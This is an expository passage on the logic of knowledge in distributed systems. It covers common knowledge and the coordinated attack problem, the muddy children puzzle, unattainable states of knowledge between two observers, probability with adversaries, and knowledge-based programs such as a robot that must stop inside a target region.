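Suppose that messages take at most two seconds and that the robots' clocks differ by at most one second. R2 sends a message timestamped 12:00:00 by its own clock. By the time either clock reads 12:00:03, the message must have arrived. The robots therefore have timestamped common knowledge, for 12:00:03, that it has arrived, and both can switch to a new radio channel when their own clocks show that time. They may switch up to a second apart. Many protocols work in numbered phases, and the phase number can serve as the clock.

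None of these weaker states helps the original generals. If a fact would never become ε-common or eventual common knowledge without messages, unreliable messages cannot change that, even if the generals acknowledge each other's messages forever and every messenger gets through. In that case, each finite statement of the form "eventually everyone will know that eventually everyone will know…" is true from the start, but eventual common knowledge never arises. The fixed-point definition of eventual common knowledge is therefore stronger than all these finite statements together, although for ordinary common knowledge the two are equivalent.

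Halpern and Moses also explain why people can often safely act as if they had common knowledge. A smaller system might contain only the runs in which everyone hears an announcement at exactly the same moment. If every history that an agent can have in the real system also occurs in the smaller one, no agent will observe anything that contradicts the assumption of perfect timing. Acting on the assumption too early can still cause trouble. When a database records a transaction at several sites, some sites record it slightly before others, and a program that reads two sites in between may get inconsistent answers.

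### Three muddy children

A public announcement can give people useful information even if they all already knew the announced fact. Suppose Alice, Bob and Carol all have mud on their foreheads, and each sees the others' foreheads but not their own. Their father says, "At least one of you has mud on your head." He then asks repeatedly whether any of them can prove that they are muddy, and they answer truthfully and at the same time. They all say no the first two times and yes the third.

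Every child can see two muddy foreheads, so before the father speaks, everyone knows his statement, m, and everyone knows that everyone knows it. But Alice considers it possible that she is clean. If she were, Bob would see mud only on Carol and would consider it possible that he was clean too. In that case, Carol would see no mud. So Alice does not know that Bob knows that Carol knows m. In symbols, E² m is true but E³ m is false.

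With three foreheads there are eight possible combinations of clean and muddy. The father's statement publicly rules out the one in which everyone is clean, which leaves seven. If exactly one child were muddy, that child would see two clean foreheads and say yes to the first question. The first round of noes therefore rules out three more combinations and leaves four. If exactly two were muddy, those two would say yes to the second question, so the second round of noes rules out another three and leaves only the combination in which all three are muddy.

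Without the announcement, the children would learn nothing from the father's question, however often he asked it. In each of the eight combinations, every child would have to consider both possibilities for their own forehead, so a no would be certain in advance and would rule nothing out. Telling each child m in secret would not help, because Alice would still not know what Bob knew about Carol. The children need only E³ m to solve the puzzle, whereas no finite level is enough for the generals. The announcement supplies every level at once, provided we assume the children all hear it at the same moment.

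### News travels along chains of messages

In *How Processes Learn* (1985), K. Mani Chandy and Jayadev Misra analyzed how knowledge spreads in asynchronous systems, which have no shared clock and no limit on message delay. They showed that a process can learn of an event at another process only through a chain of messages that starts at the other process after the event. The chain may pass through any number of intermediate processes.

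The reason follows from the definition of K. Suppose that machine A writes a file, and no chain of messages leads from that event to machine C. Then C's history is the same in another possible run where A is slow and has not written the file yet, so C does not know that the file exists. Nested knowledge requires longer chains. For C to know that B knows about the file, a chain has to run from A to B and then on to C, which is why the generals need one more crossing for each level.

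Halpern and Moses also credit Chandy and Misra with proving that agents can neither gain nor lose common knowledge in completely asynchronous systems with unreliable messages. Halpern and Moses's own theorem on timing extends this result to any system in which the start of a run is reachable from every later point.

In *An Epistemic Analysis of Random Coordinated Attack*, Lehnherr and Rajsbaum (2026) make the link between chains and levels exact for processes that exchange messages in rounds, where any message may get lost. A process reaches level 1 when it has heard from every other process, directly or through others. It reaches level 2 when it has learned that all the others are at level 1, and so on. Lehnherr and Rajsbaum proved that a process is at level n exactly when it knows Eⁿ⁻¹ of the starting values but not Eⁿ.

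Clocks also let agents learn from silence. Halpern and Moses describe two robots with perfectly synchronised clocks that send each other "OK" at time 0. At each later time k, a robot sends another "OK" only if it has received k of them so far. If a message goes missing, the robot that should have received it detects the failure and sends nothing, so the other robot detects it within one more time unit. The failure becomes ε-common knowledge, with ε equal to one time unit.

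Later work has studied how much timing information helps agents coordinate. In an ordered response, several agents must act in a fixed order. Without timing information, each must wait for a chain of messages from the one before. *Probable Approximate Coordination* (2023) showed that agents can do significantly better if delivery times follow a known exponential distribution, though the guarantee is then only probable and approximate. For agents that must act at exact intervals, such as one five seconds after another, *Timely Common Knowledge* (2013) credits Ido Ben-Zvi and Moses with a form of common knowledge based on what each agent knows at its own set time.

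### Fischer and Immerman's objection

In 1985, Fischer and Immerman objected that the first version of Halpern and Moses's paper, published the year before, did not define its concepts rigorously. They showed that its theorems were true on one reading and false on another.

They first defined a protocol as a set of local states for each participant, a set of initial global states and a relation that gives the possible next global states. They called a protocol totally asynchronous if each step changes the local states of at most two participants, such as a processor and the buffer that holds its outgoing message. In a group of three or more, every step then leaves at least one member's state unchanged. That member cannot tell the new global state from the old one, so the same global states remain reachable and the group gains no common knowledge.

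The counterexample is a pair of protocols in which processors send and receive the same messages in rounds. In protocol A, the processors take their steps one at a time, and no new common knowledge arises. Protocol B counts only the global states in which all the processors are at the start of the same round, and treats everything in between as a single step. In B, it is common knowledge in each round which round it is. The protocols differ only in when a processor's knowledge is assessed. Both definitions of knowledge satisfy S5, so we cannot use the axioms to decide which one is right.

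Soon afterwards, Moses's dissertation of March 1986 included a chapter on a formal model, and the 1990 paper defines runs, histories and knowledge precisely and lists the conditions that each theorem needs. This answers the complaint about informality. The counterexample still stands, but the theory now accounts for it. Protocol B corresponds to a system in which rounds change simultaneously, and Halpern and Moses agree that such a system can have common knowledge. Their argument about acting as if timing were perfect also covers protocols that work in phases, as long as no message ever arrives in the wrong phase. An analyst can then treat a protocol like A as if it were B, but has to justify doing so.

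Fischer and Immerman also found that finite memory limits the depth of nested knowledge. If some member of a group has only r possible local states, 2r − 1 levels of "everyone knows" amount to common knowledge. Together with Halpern and Moses's theorem, this means that if one general is a machine with ten states, the generals can never reach 19 levels of knowledge about the plan, no matter how many messages arrive.

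### Later results

*Common Knowledge, Regained* proposes a definition of common knowledge that ties each agent's knowledge to an event in that agent's own history, so the agents don't have to know the fact simultaneously. For example, a fact can be common knowledge between A as she sends a message and B as he receives it. A knows when she sends the message that B will receive it and will then know that she knew the fact when she sent it, and so on. Agents can have this kind of common knowledge of what a message says if and only if, in every run, either both events happen or neither does. The events can be hours apart, as when a carrier pigeon that always arrives takes between seven and eight hours to deliver a note.

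In the paper's version of the two generals problem, an emissary sets out around noon and is certain to arrive within two hours. Each general needs an hour to prepare for an attack at sundown. A prepares on sending the emissary and B on receiving him, and they attack together at sundown. The new definition explains why this works even though common knowledge in the old sense does not arise in time. The attack can be simultaneous only because both generals can recognise sundown, which acts as a shared clock. If the enemy might capture the emissary, the sending and the receiving no longer always occur together, and the generals again cannot coordinate an attack.

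Namachivayam (2026), in *Topological Semantics for Common Inductive Knowledge*, considers scientists who are not allowed to communicate. Each runs private experiments, must decide whether to affirm a hypothesis, and can take back a conclusion only a limited number of times. They must all end up with the same conclusion, and it must not be a false positive. Namachivayam developed a logic for working out when this is possible. The scientists only have to agree in the long run, which is a much weaker goal than a joint attack at dawn.

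Other researchers have kept the unreliable messengers and asked how small the risk of disagreement can be. George Varghese and Nancy Lynch found a randomised protocol for generals who have R rounds to exchange messages. One general secretly picks a random number k from 1 to R and includes it in every message. At the end, a general attacks if he knows k, knows that both are willing, and has reached at least level k. The generals' levels never differ by more than one, so they disagree only if k equals the higher level. An enemy who chooses which messengers to capture without knowing k can so make them disagree with probability at most 1/R.

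Varghese and Lynch also proved that no protocol can reduce the risk below 1/(R + 1) if two willing generals must attack when every message arrives. In 2026, Lehnherr and Rajsbaum proved that the lowest possible risk is 1/R. A general who hears nothing must stay in camp, because the other may be unwilling, so the probability of attacking is 0. When every message arrives, it is 1. Lehnherr and Rajsbaum connect these two cases by a series of runs in which each run looks the same as the next to one of the generals. The probability of attacking can rise only R times along the series, each time by no more than the risk of disagreement, so that risk must be at least 1/R. With 100 rounds, the lowest possible risk is 1 percent.

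The outlook is much better if messages get lost by chance and not through an enemy's choices. Patt-Shamir and colleagues (2026), in *Consensus with Stochastic Broadcast*, study processes that must agree on 0 or 1, and must choose a value if all of them start with it. Each broadcast succeeds with probability p and fails with probability q = 1 − p, and the sender does not find out which. For two processes and r rounds, earlier work by the same group had established the lowest possible risk of disagreement:

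(min{p² + q², q})^r

If nine out of ten messages get through, ten rounds reduce the risk to one in ten billion, whereas the generals' enemy could keep it at one in ten. With three processes and a single round, the lowest possible risk is 2p²q + q³ when p is at most 2/3, and q when p is higher, where p is the chance that a message arrives and q the chance that it is lost. With three or more processes, repeating the best one-round method is no longer the best way to use several rounds. The risk still falls exponentially with the number of rounds, but it never reaches zero unless every message is certain to arrive.

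## Two observers of one environment

States of knowledge other than common knowledge can also be unattainable. Fagin and colleagues call a state of knowledge attainable in a system if it occurs at some point of that system. They give an example of a state that involves only two agents, Alice and Bob, and one fact about their environment. Whether this state is attainable depends on how Alice and Bob get information from the environment and whether the environment can interfere with them afterwards.

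The example comes from earlier work by Fagin and Vardi on robots that observe their surroundings and then exchange messages about them. These robots never forget anything and send only messages that they know to be true. Let p be the fact that it is raining in San Francisco, and suppose that nothing else about the environment matters. Alice does not know whether it is raining, but she knows that one of the following is the case:

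- It is raining, and Bob knows that it is.
- It is not raining, and Bob does not know that it is not.

In symbols, Alice's state is

¬K_A p ∧ ¬K_A ¬p ∧ K_A((p ∧ K_B p) ∨ (¬p ∧ ¬K_B ¬p))

S5, the standard logic of knowledge, allows this. Yet Fagin and Vardi proved that their robots can never be in such a state.

### Why it seems impossible

The informal argument has five steps.

1. Suppose it is not raining. Alice does not know this, and it follows from what she knows about Bob that he doesn't know it either.
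2. Bob cannot know that it is raining, because it isn't. He could therefore truthfully tell Alice, "I don't know that it's raining."
3. Alice would then rule out the case in which it is raining and Bob knows it, and conclude that it is not raining.
4. But two people with no information about the weather cannot find out about it just by talking to each other. The supposition in step 1 must be wrong, so it is raining.
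5. The argument relies only on what Alice knows, so it is raining at every point where she has the same local state. Alice therefore knows that it is raining, which contradicts the description of her state.

Each step looks harmless. But Fagin and colleagues describe three situations in which Alice does end up in this state.

### Three situations in which it happens

In the first situation, p is the fact that the communication line between Alice and Bob is up. Alice sends "Hello", and Bob receives it, so he knows p. Alice doesn't know p, because she cannot tell whether her message arrived. But she knows that if the line is up, Bob knows p. She also knows that if the line is down, Bob has heard nothing and cannot tell whether the line is down or she never sent anything. The argument ruled out this situation, but it fails here because Bob's message in step 2 could never reach Alice if the line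 were down.

Now suppose there is a separate link in each direction. The link from Bob to Alice never fails, and p is the fact that the link from Alice to Bob is up. Alice's "Hello" again puts her in the supposedly impossible state. This time Bob's "I don't know that the link is up" would certainly reach her, so the fault is instead in step 4. Before Alice sent her message, she and Bob together had no information about the link. Sending the message tested the link, so if Bob has not received it, the two of them together have enough information to work out that the link is down.

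In the third situation, Alice knows that if Bob knows p he will always remember it, but that if he knows p is false he may forget. Bob first tells her that he knows whether p is true, and later that he does not know that p is false. Alice can conclude that either p is true and Bob knows it, or p is false and Bob once knew this but has forgotten.

Simple machines can behave this way, though Fagin and colleagues admit that it may seem contrived. In a constructed example, Bob is a fire detector that takes one reading when it starts up. The reading sometimes fails, leaving the display blank. If it succeeds, the detector signals to Alice that it has a reading, but not which one. It stores FIRE permanently and erases CLEAR after a minute. After that minute, Alice knows that either there is a fire and the detector knows it, or there is no fire and the detector no longer knows that.

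### The three assumptions

The situations helped Fagin and colleagues identify exactly what the argument assumes. In their model, the state of the environment, e, stays the same throughout each run. The model can still cover sensors on changing terrain, because they usually communicate about readings from one particular time, and e can describe the terrain at that time. The argument then needs three assumptions.

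An agent never forgets if its present local state determines the whole sequence of local states it has been through, ignoring immediate repetitions. A thermometer that can go from LOW to MID and back to LOW fails this condition, because it reads LOW both before and after the change. An agent that never forgets generally needs unlimited memory, although finite memory is enough for a short interaction. The textbook *Reasoning About Knowledge* (1995), by Fagin, Halpern, Moses and Vardi, calls this property perfect recall. An agent with perfect recall keeps its knowledge of any fact that stays true once it is true, but it can lose other knowledge, such as that it is now time 0 or that it is ignorant of something it later learns.

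Initial states set by observing the environment. For each agent i and environment state e, there is a set L(i, e) of local states in which the agent could start. A sensor might pick up everything about e, only part of it or nothing at all, so the set can have several members. The possible initial global states are all the combinations

⟨e, l₁, …, lₙ⟩ with each lᵢ in L(i, e)

Since every combination is possible, what one agent observes places no limit on what another can observe in the same environment.

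Transitions are independent of the environment if, whenever two initial global states differ only in the state of the environment, for every run from one there is a run from the other in which all the agents have the same local states at the same times. Under this condition, rain can affect what Alice and Bob observe at the start, but not what happens to their messages afterwards.

### The missing global state

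Alice's state of knowledge requires at least three global states. In the table, a and a′ are Alice's local states, and b and b′ are Bob's.

| Global state | Environment | Alice | Bob | Does Bob know that it is raining? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Raining | a | b | Yes |
| 2 | Not raining | a | b′ | No |
| 3 | Raining | a′ | b′ | No |
| 4 (missing) | Raining | a | b′ | No |

In local state a, Alice considers states 1 and 2 possible, so she does not know whether it is raining. State 3 is needed because Bob must not know in state 2 that it isn't raining, so his local state b′ must also occur in a state where it is raining. Alice's local state in state 3 must differ from a, since otherwise she would consider it possible in a that it is raining and Bob doesn't know it.

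State 4 must be missing for the same reason. Yet each pair of its parts occurs together in another state: a with rain in state 1, b′ with rain in state 3, and a with b′ in state 2. The pasting condition requires such parts to combine, so if the agents' local states l₁, …, lₙ occur together at some point, and each also occurs separately with the environment state e, then ⟨e, l₁, …, lₙ⟩ must be a global state of the system.

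The three assumptions guarantee this. For the states in the table, the reasoning goes as follows.

1. Take a run that reaches state 2. Since Alice never forgets, she has been through the same local states in every run where she reaches a, including a run that reaches state 1, where it is raining. Her starting state in the run to state 2 is therefore one in which she could also start when it is raining.
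2. The same reasoning with state 3 shows that Bob's starting state in the run to state 2 is also possible when it is raining.
3. Since their observations do not limit each other, Alice and Bob can both start in these local states in a single run with rain.
4. Since transitions are independent of the environment, they can then go through the same local states as in the run to state 2. This leads to state 4.

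Once state 4 is in the system, Alice can no longer be sure in local state a that Bob knows about any rain, so the puzzling state of knowledge disappears. Fagin and colleagues also prove the converse, that any state of knowledge satisfying the pasting condition is attainable in some system that meets all three assumptions. The first three rows form a valid diagram of possible worlds, but Alice and Bob could never reach the situation it shows by observing the weather independently, remembering everything and talking.

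### An extra axiom

Since S5 allows states of knowledge that such observers cannot reach, it is no longer complete for them. Fagin and colleagues repair it with one axiom. Let D stand for distributed knowledge, the knowledge a group would have if its members pooled their local states. For every environment state e,

D ¬e → K₁ ¬e ∨ … ∨ Kₙ ¬e

If the group's pooled information rules out an environment state e, some member rules it out alone. This is because if no member rules out e, each member's local state also occurs with e, and by the pasting condition these local states all occur with e at once, so the pooled information doesn't rule out e either. S5 with this axiom and the usual axioms for distributed knowledge is sound and complete for systems that meet the three assumptions, whether or not the agents share a clock.

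The axiom applies to each complete environment state separately, so a group can still learn something that none of its members knows by combining what they have excluded. Suppose Alice knows that it is raining, and Bob knows that it is windy whenever it rains. Together they can work out that it is windy, though neither knows it. "It is not windy" covers two environment states, one with rain and one without. Bob rules out the state with rain and no wind, and Alice rules out both states without rain.

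There is also a version for a language without D. Let φ be any statement built only from claims about what agents know, using "and", "or" and "not". Then, for each agent i,

Kᵢ(φ → ¬e) → Kᵢ(φ → (K₁ ¬e ∨ … ∨ Kₙ ¬e))

This formula, which Fagin and colleagues call "rather mysterious", applies to Alice. Let e be rain and let φ be "Bob does not know that it is raining". Alice knows that if φ is true, it isn't raining. By the axiom, she also knows that if φ is true, then she or Bob knows that it isn't raining. But she considers it possible that it isn't raining and neither of them knows it. She cannot both know the former and consider the latter possible, so her state is impossible.

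### Dropping one assumption

Dropping any one of the three assumptions makes every state of knowledge that S5 allows attainable again, and S5 is then complete without the extra axiom. The one-way link violates only the assumption about transitions, and the fire detector violates only the assumption about forgetting.

For the remaining assumption, about initial observations, consider a constructed example in which Alice has an east window and Bob a west window. Rain always comes with wind from one side, so it wets exactly one of the two windows. The same global state is missing from all three systems:

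| Global state | Windows | One-way link | Fire detector |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Rain; Alice's window dry, Bob's wet | Link up; Alice has sent, Bob has received | Fire; Alice has the signal, detector shows FIRE |
| 2 | No rain; both windows dry | Link down; Alice has sent, Bob has received nothing | No fire; Alice has the signal, detector blank |
| 3 | Rain; Alice's window wet, Bob's dry | Link up; Alice has not sent, Bob has received nothing | Fire; Alice has no signal, detector blank |
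| 4 (missing) | Rain; both windows dry | Link up; Alice has sent, Bob has received nothing | Fire; Alice has the signal, detector blank |

(For the detector, the rows in which Alice has the signal describe the situation after the minute is over.)

The windows example also shows that whether the assumptions hold depends on what the analyst counts as the environment. If the environment is just "rain" or "no rain", the two observations are not independent, because one window must be wet when it rains. If the analyst includes the wind direction, there are three environment states: rain from the east, rain from the west and no rain. Each window's state then depends only on the environment, and all three assumptions hold. Alice can still be in the puzzling state about rain, but this no longer violates the extra axiom. When both windows are dry, Alice rules out rain from the east and Bob rules out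 rain from the west. The proof of impossibility does not apply here because it requires that p pick out a single environment state, and "it is raining" now covers two.

So an analyst should not add the axiom to S5 just because a system consists of sensors that exchange messages. Rosenschein's tracking circuits, for example, have finite memory and take new input at every tick, and either feature can invalidate the axiom.

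### When the system is the whole world

So far the environment has existed independently of the agents. For computer networks where it consists only of the machines' own starting values, Fagin and colleagues show that if the machines never forget, their combined local states determine the environment at every later time, not just at the start. Everything true is then distributed knowledge:

φ → D φ

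Nothing comparable holds for the weather. Alice and Bob might both fail to observe it, and then no amount of pooling would help.

In a constructed example, a computer on a network may use a shared printer only while it holds a token. At the start, either Alice's computer has the token, Bob's has it, or it is missing. If Alice's doesn't have it, then either Bob's has it and knows that the token exists, or the token is missing and Bob's doesn't know that, because Alice's might have it. This is the puzzling state of knowledge again, but here it is ordinary. The two computers can find out that the token is missing just by combining what they know, which step 4 of the argument said could not happen. They can do this because their starting states together already contained all the information.

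S5 needs no new axioms for these networks if the language has only the K operators. The principle that everything true is distributed knowledge affects the axioms only when the language can express distributed knowledge. Fagin and colleagues published a journal version of this work in 1992.

### An environment that acts

A fixed environment state is enough to model weather readings, but not a robot whose surroundings change while it works. If an agent takes a reading in the middle of a run, the transition in its local state depends on the environment. Suppose Alice can switch on a rain alarm that only Bob can hear. If the alarm is on and it rains, Bob hears it and knows it is raining. If he hears nothing, he cannot tell whether it is dry or Alice left the alarm off. Once Alice has switched it on, she is in the puzzling state, just as she was after sending "Hello" over the link. This can happen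 even if the weather never changes, as long as it affects the agents after the start.

Later models treat such effects as actions. Halpern and Fagin (1989), in *Modelling Knowledge and Action in Distributed Systems*, defined an action as a function that turns one global state into another, and a protocol as a function from local states to actions. The textbook applies the same idea to the environment, which has its own set of actions and its own protocol. At each step, the environment and the n agents act together in a joint action:

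(aₑ, a₁, …, aₙ)

A transition function then gives the next global state. In a network with one sender and one receiver, for example, the environment has four possible actions, since it can deliver or lose the current message in each direction. A thunderstorm over a field of sensors can also be an action of the environment. In a network without a shared clock, the environment can determine when each computer takes its next step.

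An analyst who uses this model no longer has to list the possible runs by hand. The analyst specifies the initial global states, the environment's protocol and the transition function, which, together with the agents' protocols, determine the runs. Some limits on the environment, such as "every message eventually arrives", need a separate condition on whole runs. No single step can violate this limit, because the environment can always delay delivery by one more step.

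The environment is an agent only in the sense that the model gives it states and actions, and its knowledge is of no interest. *A Knowledge-based Treatment of Human-Automation Systems* (Moses and Shamo, 2013) uses three agents to analyse people who operate machines: the human, the machine and the environment, which the other two do not control. One example is a car with a warning light for low brake fluid. When the light is off, the driver knows that the fluid is not below the critical level, provided the light always works. If the system includes runs in which the light has failed, the driver does not know this.

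A designer usually takes the environment's protocol as given and has to find protocols for the agents that work for every behavior it allows. The textbook therefore describes the environment as an adversary. *Synthesis from Knowledge-Based Specifications* (van der Meyden and Vardi, 2013) treats program design as a game in which the program must have a winning strategy against its environment, so that it meets its specification even if the environment doesn't cooperate.

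Van der Meyden and Vardi use the example of a switch with a faulty indicator light. The light is never on when the switch is off, but it can be off when the switch is on. At each step the agent can flip the switch or do nothing. The environment controls whether the light works, and an unreliable timer may turn the switch off at any time. The agent sees only the light. It doesn't know the switch's position at the start, and its goal is to know that the switch is off. If the light comes on, the agent can flip the switch and will then know that it is off. But the environment can keep the light off forever, and then both positions remain possible whatever the agent does, so no program guarantees the goal, even though some runs achieve it.

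Van der Meyden and Vardi found an algorithm that determines whether a suitable program exists for a single agent that remembers all its observations, and constructs one if one does. In the worst case, this problem is no harder than designing a program that can observe everything the environment does.

### Adversaries and probability

The definition of K ignores how likely each run is. Adding probabilities is easy for a coin toss but harder for an environment's choices, which often have no known probability. Fagin and Halpern (1994), in *Reasoning About Knowledge and Probability*, give the example of an agent that receives an input bit, 0 or 1, and then tosses a fair coin. It performs a certain action if the coin matches the bit, with heads matching 1 and tails matching 0. The problem is to decide how likely a second agent, which sees neither the bit nor the coin, should consider the action.

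There are four combinations of bit and coin, and without a probability for the bit, none of the four has a probability. But the probability of the action is 1/2 whether the bit is 0 or 1, so the second agent knows that the probability is 1/2. If the coin landed heads 60 percent of the time, the probability would be 0.4 for a bit of 0 and 0.6 for a bit of 1, and the agent would know only that it was at least 0.4. In general, an analyst can fix the choices that have no probabilities, calculate the probability of a fact for each way of fixing them, and count the agent as knowing a lower bound if that bound holds in every case the agent considers possible. We can think of these choices as the moves of an adversary, like the enemy who decides which of the generals' messengers to capture.

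Halpern and Tuttle (1993), in *Knowledge, Probability, and Adversaries*, found that fixing the environment's choices does not always settle what probability an agent should assign to an event. Suppose Bob has tossed a fair coin and looked at it, but Alice has not seen it. One could say that the probability of heads is 1/2 for Alice, or that it is already 0 or 1 and she doesn't know which. According to Halpern and Tuttle, both answers are right, but for different opponents in a bet. The first is right against someone else who has not seen the coin, because Alice breaks even on average if she accepts even odds on heads. The second is right against Bob, because he can choose to offer that bet only when the coin shows tails, so she can only lose.

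Their analysis therefore uses three kinds of adversary. One makes the choices that have no probabilities. Another represents what the opponent in the bet knows. The third chooses when the bet takes place, which matters if the agent has no clock. Suppose someone tosses a fair coin ten times. Alice, who can neither see nor count the tosses, agrees to bet that the latest toss was heads. If the adversary chooses the moment in advance, she wins half the time. If it can wait for the first tails, she wins only if all ten tosses are heads, which has a probability of 1 in 1,024.

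## A robot that must stop inside a target region

In most of the cases so far, an analyst could determine which runs were possible before working out what the agents knew. This is harder when an agent's program refers to knowledge, because the possible runs then depend on the agent's actions, its actions depend on what it knows, and what it knows depends on which runs are possible.

The textbook *Reasoning About Knowledge* calls this kind of program a knowledge-based program. It is a list of cases, each pairing an action with an ordinary test on the agent's local state, a test of what the agent knows, or both. For example, a child in the muddy children puzzle who hears the question is to answer "yes" if they know whether they are muddy, and "no" otherwise.

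The advantage is that one program can suit many settings. Suppose a sender has to transmit one bit, and its program is to keep sending the bit until it knows that the receiver knows the bit's value. If messages can get lost, the sender keeps sending until it gets some kind of acknowledgement. If every message arrives in the round it is sent, the sender sends the bit once and needs no acknowledgement. If the bit's value is already common knowledge, the sender sends nothing.

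A computer can't run such a program directly, because the result of a knowledge test depends on the whole system and not just on the computer's memory. Someone has to replace each knowledge test with a test on the local state that gives the same result in every situation that arises. The resulting ordinary program is called an implementation.

### Stopping with an imprecise sensor

Brafman, Latombe and colleagues (1994), in *Knowledge as a Tool in Motion Planning and Uncertainty*, looked for rules that tell a moving robot when to stop. A rule is sound if the robot stops only inside its target region, and complete if it always stops eventually. The textbook uses a simple version of the problem:

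- A robot starts at cell 0 of a track with cells 0, 1, 2 and so on.
- At each step, the environment either moves the robot one cell to the right or leaves it where it is. If the robot never halts, the environment moves it infinitely often.
- The sensor reading is off by at most one, so at cell 4 it is 3, 4 or 5.
- The robot can only halt or do nothing. Once it halts, it stays where it is.
- Its local state is just the current reading. It has no memory and no clock.

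The target region is cells 2, 3 and 4, and the robot's program is "halt when you know that you are in the region". According to Gammie's *Verified Synthesis of Knowledge-Based Programs in Finite Synchronous Environments* (2025), a simple implementation is to halt when the sensor reads at least 3.

1. If the reading is 2 or less, the robot could be at cell 1 or 0, so it doesn't know that it is in the region and must not halt.
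2. If the reading is 3, the robot is at cell 2, 3 or 4, so it knows that it is in the region.
3. A reading of 4 is compatible with cell 5, and a reading of 5 with cells 5 and 6. But the robot can reach cell 5 only by passing through cell 4 without halting. At cell 4 the reading is 3, 4 or 5, and the rule makes the robot halt at all three. It therefore never reaches cell 5.
4. A reading of 4 thus means that the robot is at cell 3 or 4, and a reading of 5 means that it is at cell 4. In both cases it knows that it is in the region.

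The rule is sound and complete because the environment keeps moving the robot until it halts, and it halts no later than cell 4.

The third step assumes that the robot halts at readings of 4 and 5 in order to show that it knows enough to halt at those readings. The sensor is the same as that of a robot that never halts, but the readings carry more information:

| Reading | Possible cells if the robot never halts | Possible cells if it halts at 3 or more |
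|---|---|---|
| 2 | 1, 2, 3 | 1, 2, 3 |
| 3 | 2, 3, 4 | 2, 3, 4 |
| 4 | 3, 4, 5 | 3, 4 |
| 5 | 4, 5, 6 | 4 |
| 6 | 5, 6, 7 | does not occur |

The definition of an implementation permits this kind of circularity. Let I be a system, and let Pg be a knowledge-based program. If we use I to answer all the knowledge tests in Pg, we get an ordinary program, written Pg^I. The system I represents Pg if the runs of this ordinary program are exactly the runs in I:

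I = runs(Pg^I)

Mathematically, I is a fixed point. To test a proposed implementation, one generates its runs, works out what the agent knows in them and sees whether the agent acts as Pg requires. "Halt at 3 or more" passes this test.

### A second implementation

This equation has more than one solution. Suppose the robot halts only when the reading is exactly 3. It can then pass through cells 2, 3 and 4 with readings of 2, 4 and 5, and continue to cell 5 and beyond. Readings of 4 and 5 can therefore occur outside the region, so the robot does not know at those readings that it is inside. It knows this only at a reading of 3, which is when it halts, so this rule is also an implementation.

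There are no other implementations, except ones that differ only at readings that never occur. Every implementation must halt at 3 and must not halt at 2 or less. If the robot halts at both 4 and 5, it never gets past cell 4. If it doesn't halt at one or both of them, it can reach cell 5, where the reading may be 4, 5 or 6. None of these readings then guarantees that the robot is in the region, and neither does any higher reading, so it must not halt at any of them.

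Both rules are sound, but only the first is complete. If the robot moves one cell at every step and the three possible readings are equally likely, the second rule misses the region with probability (2/3)³, or about 30 percent. A robot that has missed the region never gets another reading of 3. The knowledge-based program gives no reason to prefer the first rule, because a robot that doesn't stop at a reading of 4 really doesn't know where it is. Brafman and colleagues offered their robot problem as a natural example of a program without a canonical implementation.

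The ambiguity depends on the region having a far edge. *The complexity of approximations for epistemic synthesis* (Huang and van der Meyden, 2016) describes two robots, A and B, which start at opposite ends of a track with cells 0 to 10 and must meet at cell 2 or higher without colliding. A moves right until it knows that it is at cell 2 or higher. A reading of 3 or more is enough for A to know this, whatever its program is. B moves left as long as it knows that the next cell will always be clear of A.

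With perfect sensors, A stops at cell 2 and B at cell 3. If the readings can be off by one, A stops at cell 2, 3 or 4, and B at cell 5, 6 or 7. When B's sensor reads 6, for instance, B could be at cell 5 and A at cell 4, so B has to stop. The robots end up between one and five cells apart.

Part of the proof that A and B do not collide works for any sensor. B moves only when it knows that the next cell is clear, and whatever it knows is true, so B never causes a collision. The rest of the proof depends on A's sensor, because without a working one A would never know where it was, so it would never halt and could run into B. A rule that stopped A only at readings of 4 or more would also be safe, but it would not implement the program, because at a reading of 3 A would keep moving even though it knew it could stop.

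### Programs that refer to the future

The textbook has a smaller example with two implementations. An agent's whole local state is a single bit, initially 0. Its program is "if you know that the bit will eventually be 1, set it to 1". If the agent never sets the bit, it never knows that the bit will be 1, so doing nothing is correct. If it sets the bit in the first round, it knows from the start that the bit will be 1, so this is correct too. It cannot wait until a later round, because it would already know in the first round that the bit would eventually be 1.

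If the program is changed to "if you know that the bit will never be 1, set it to 1", it has no implementation. If the agent never sets the bit, it knows that the bit will never be 1, so it should have set it. If it does set the bit, it never knows that the bit will stay 0, so it should have left it alone. Allowing both histories doesn't help, since an agent that can't rule out setting the bit doesn't know that it will stay 0, and so must do nothing.

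Both programs are artificial, but the same problem can arise in ordinary protocol design. Halpern and Moses (2003), in *Using Counterfactuals in Knowledge-Based Programming*, consider a network in which every message arrives after exactly five rounds. A sender that repeats a bit until it receives an acknowledgement sends the bit ten times. A sender that stops as soon as it knows that the receiver has the bit sends it five times. One message would be enough, so a natural improvement is for the sender to stop once it knows that the receiver will eventually get the bit.

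This program has no implementation. If the sender is going to send the bit, it already knows that the bit will arrive, so it should not send it. If the sender is never going to send the bit, it does not know that the bit will arrive, so it should send it. A draft of the textbook included this program, and the writers took several months to notice the problem.

The trouble arises because an agent knows which program it is running. The designer wanted the sender to stop once the bit would arrive even if the sender did nothing more. An ordinary "if … then" cannot express this, because "if I send nothing now, the bit will arrive" counts as true whenever the sender does send something. The sender would therefore be allowed to stop whenever it was sending.

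Halpern and Moses instead use a counterfactual about what happens in the most similar runs in which the sender stays silent. This requires a larger set of runs, including some in which the sender departs from its program, so the sender no longer knows that it will follow the program. They therefore rank the runs by plausibility, with those that follow the program first, and replace knowledge with belief. The sender believes whatever is true in all the most plausible runs compatible with its local state. It transmits the bit once and stops if similarity is judged in the way they consider most reasonable.

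Two agents' programs can also be impossible to follow together. In Huang and van der Meyden's example, Alice and Bob are going on a picnic and cannot communicate beforehand. Each will bring cheese if they know there will be wine, and otherwise will bring wine. If there is going to be wine, both know it, since each knows both programs, so both bring cheese and there is no wine. If there isn't going to be wine, both bring wine. Alice can't bring wine while Bob brings cheese either, because she would then know there was going to be wine and should have brought cheese.

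Knowledge-based programs can also stop meeting a requirement when their surroundings become more predictable. An ordinary program that meets a requirement in every run still meets it after a designer rules out some of the runs, but a knowledge-based program may not. Sanders pointed out this failure of monotonicity, and Halpern (2000) argues in *A note on knowledge-based programs and specifications* that it is a feature. For example, the sender described earlier transmits a bit until it knows that the receiver knows it. If the bit can be 0 or 1, the sender always transmits at least one message. If a designer rules out all the runs in which the bit is 1, the receiver knows the bit from the start and the sender transmits nothing. But the program's purpose was never to send at least one message, and staying silent is sensible when the receiver needs no information.

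### When there is exactly one implementation

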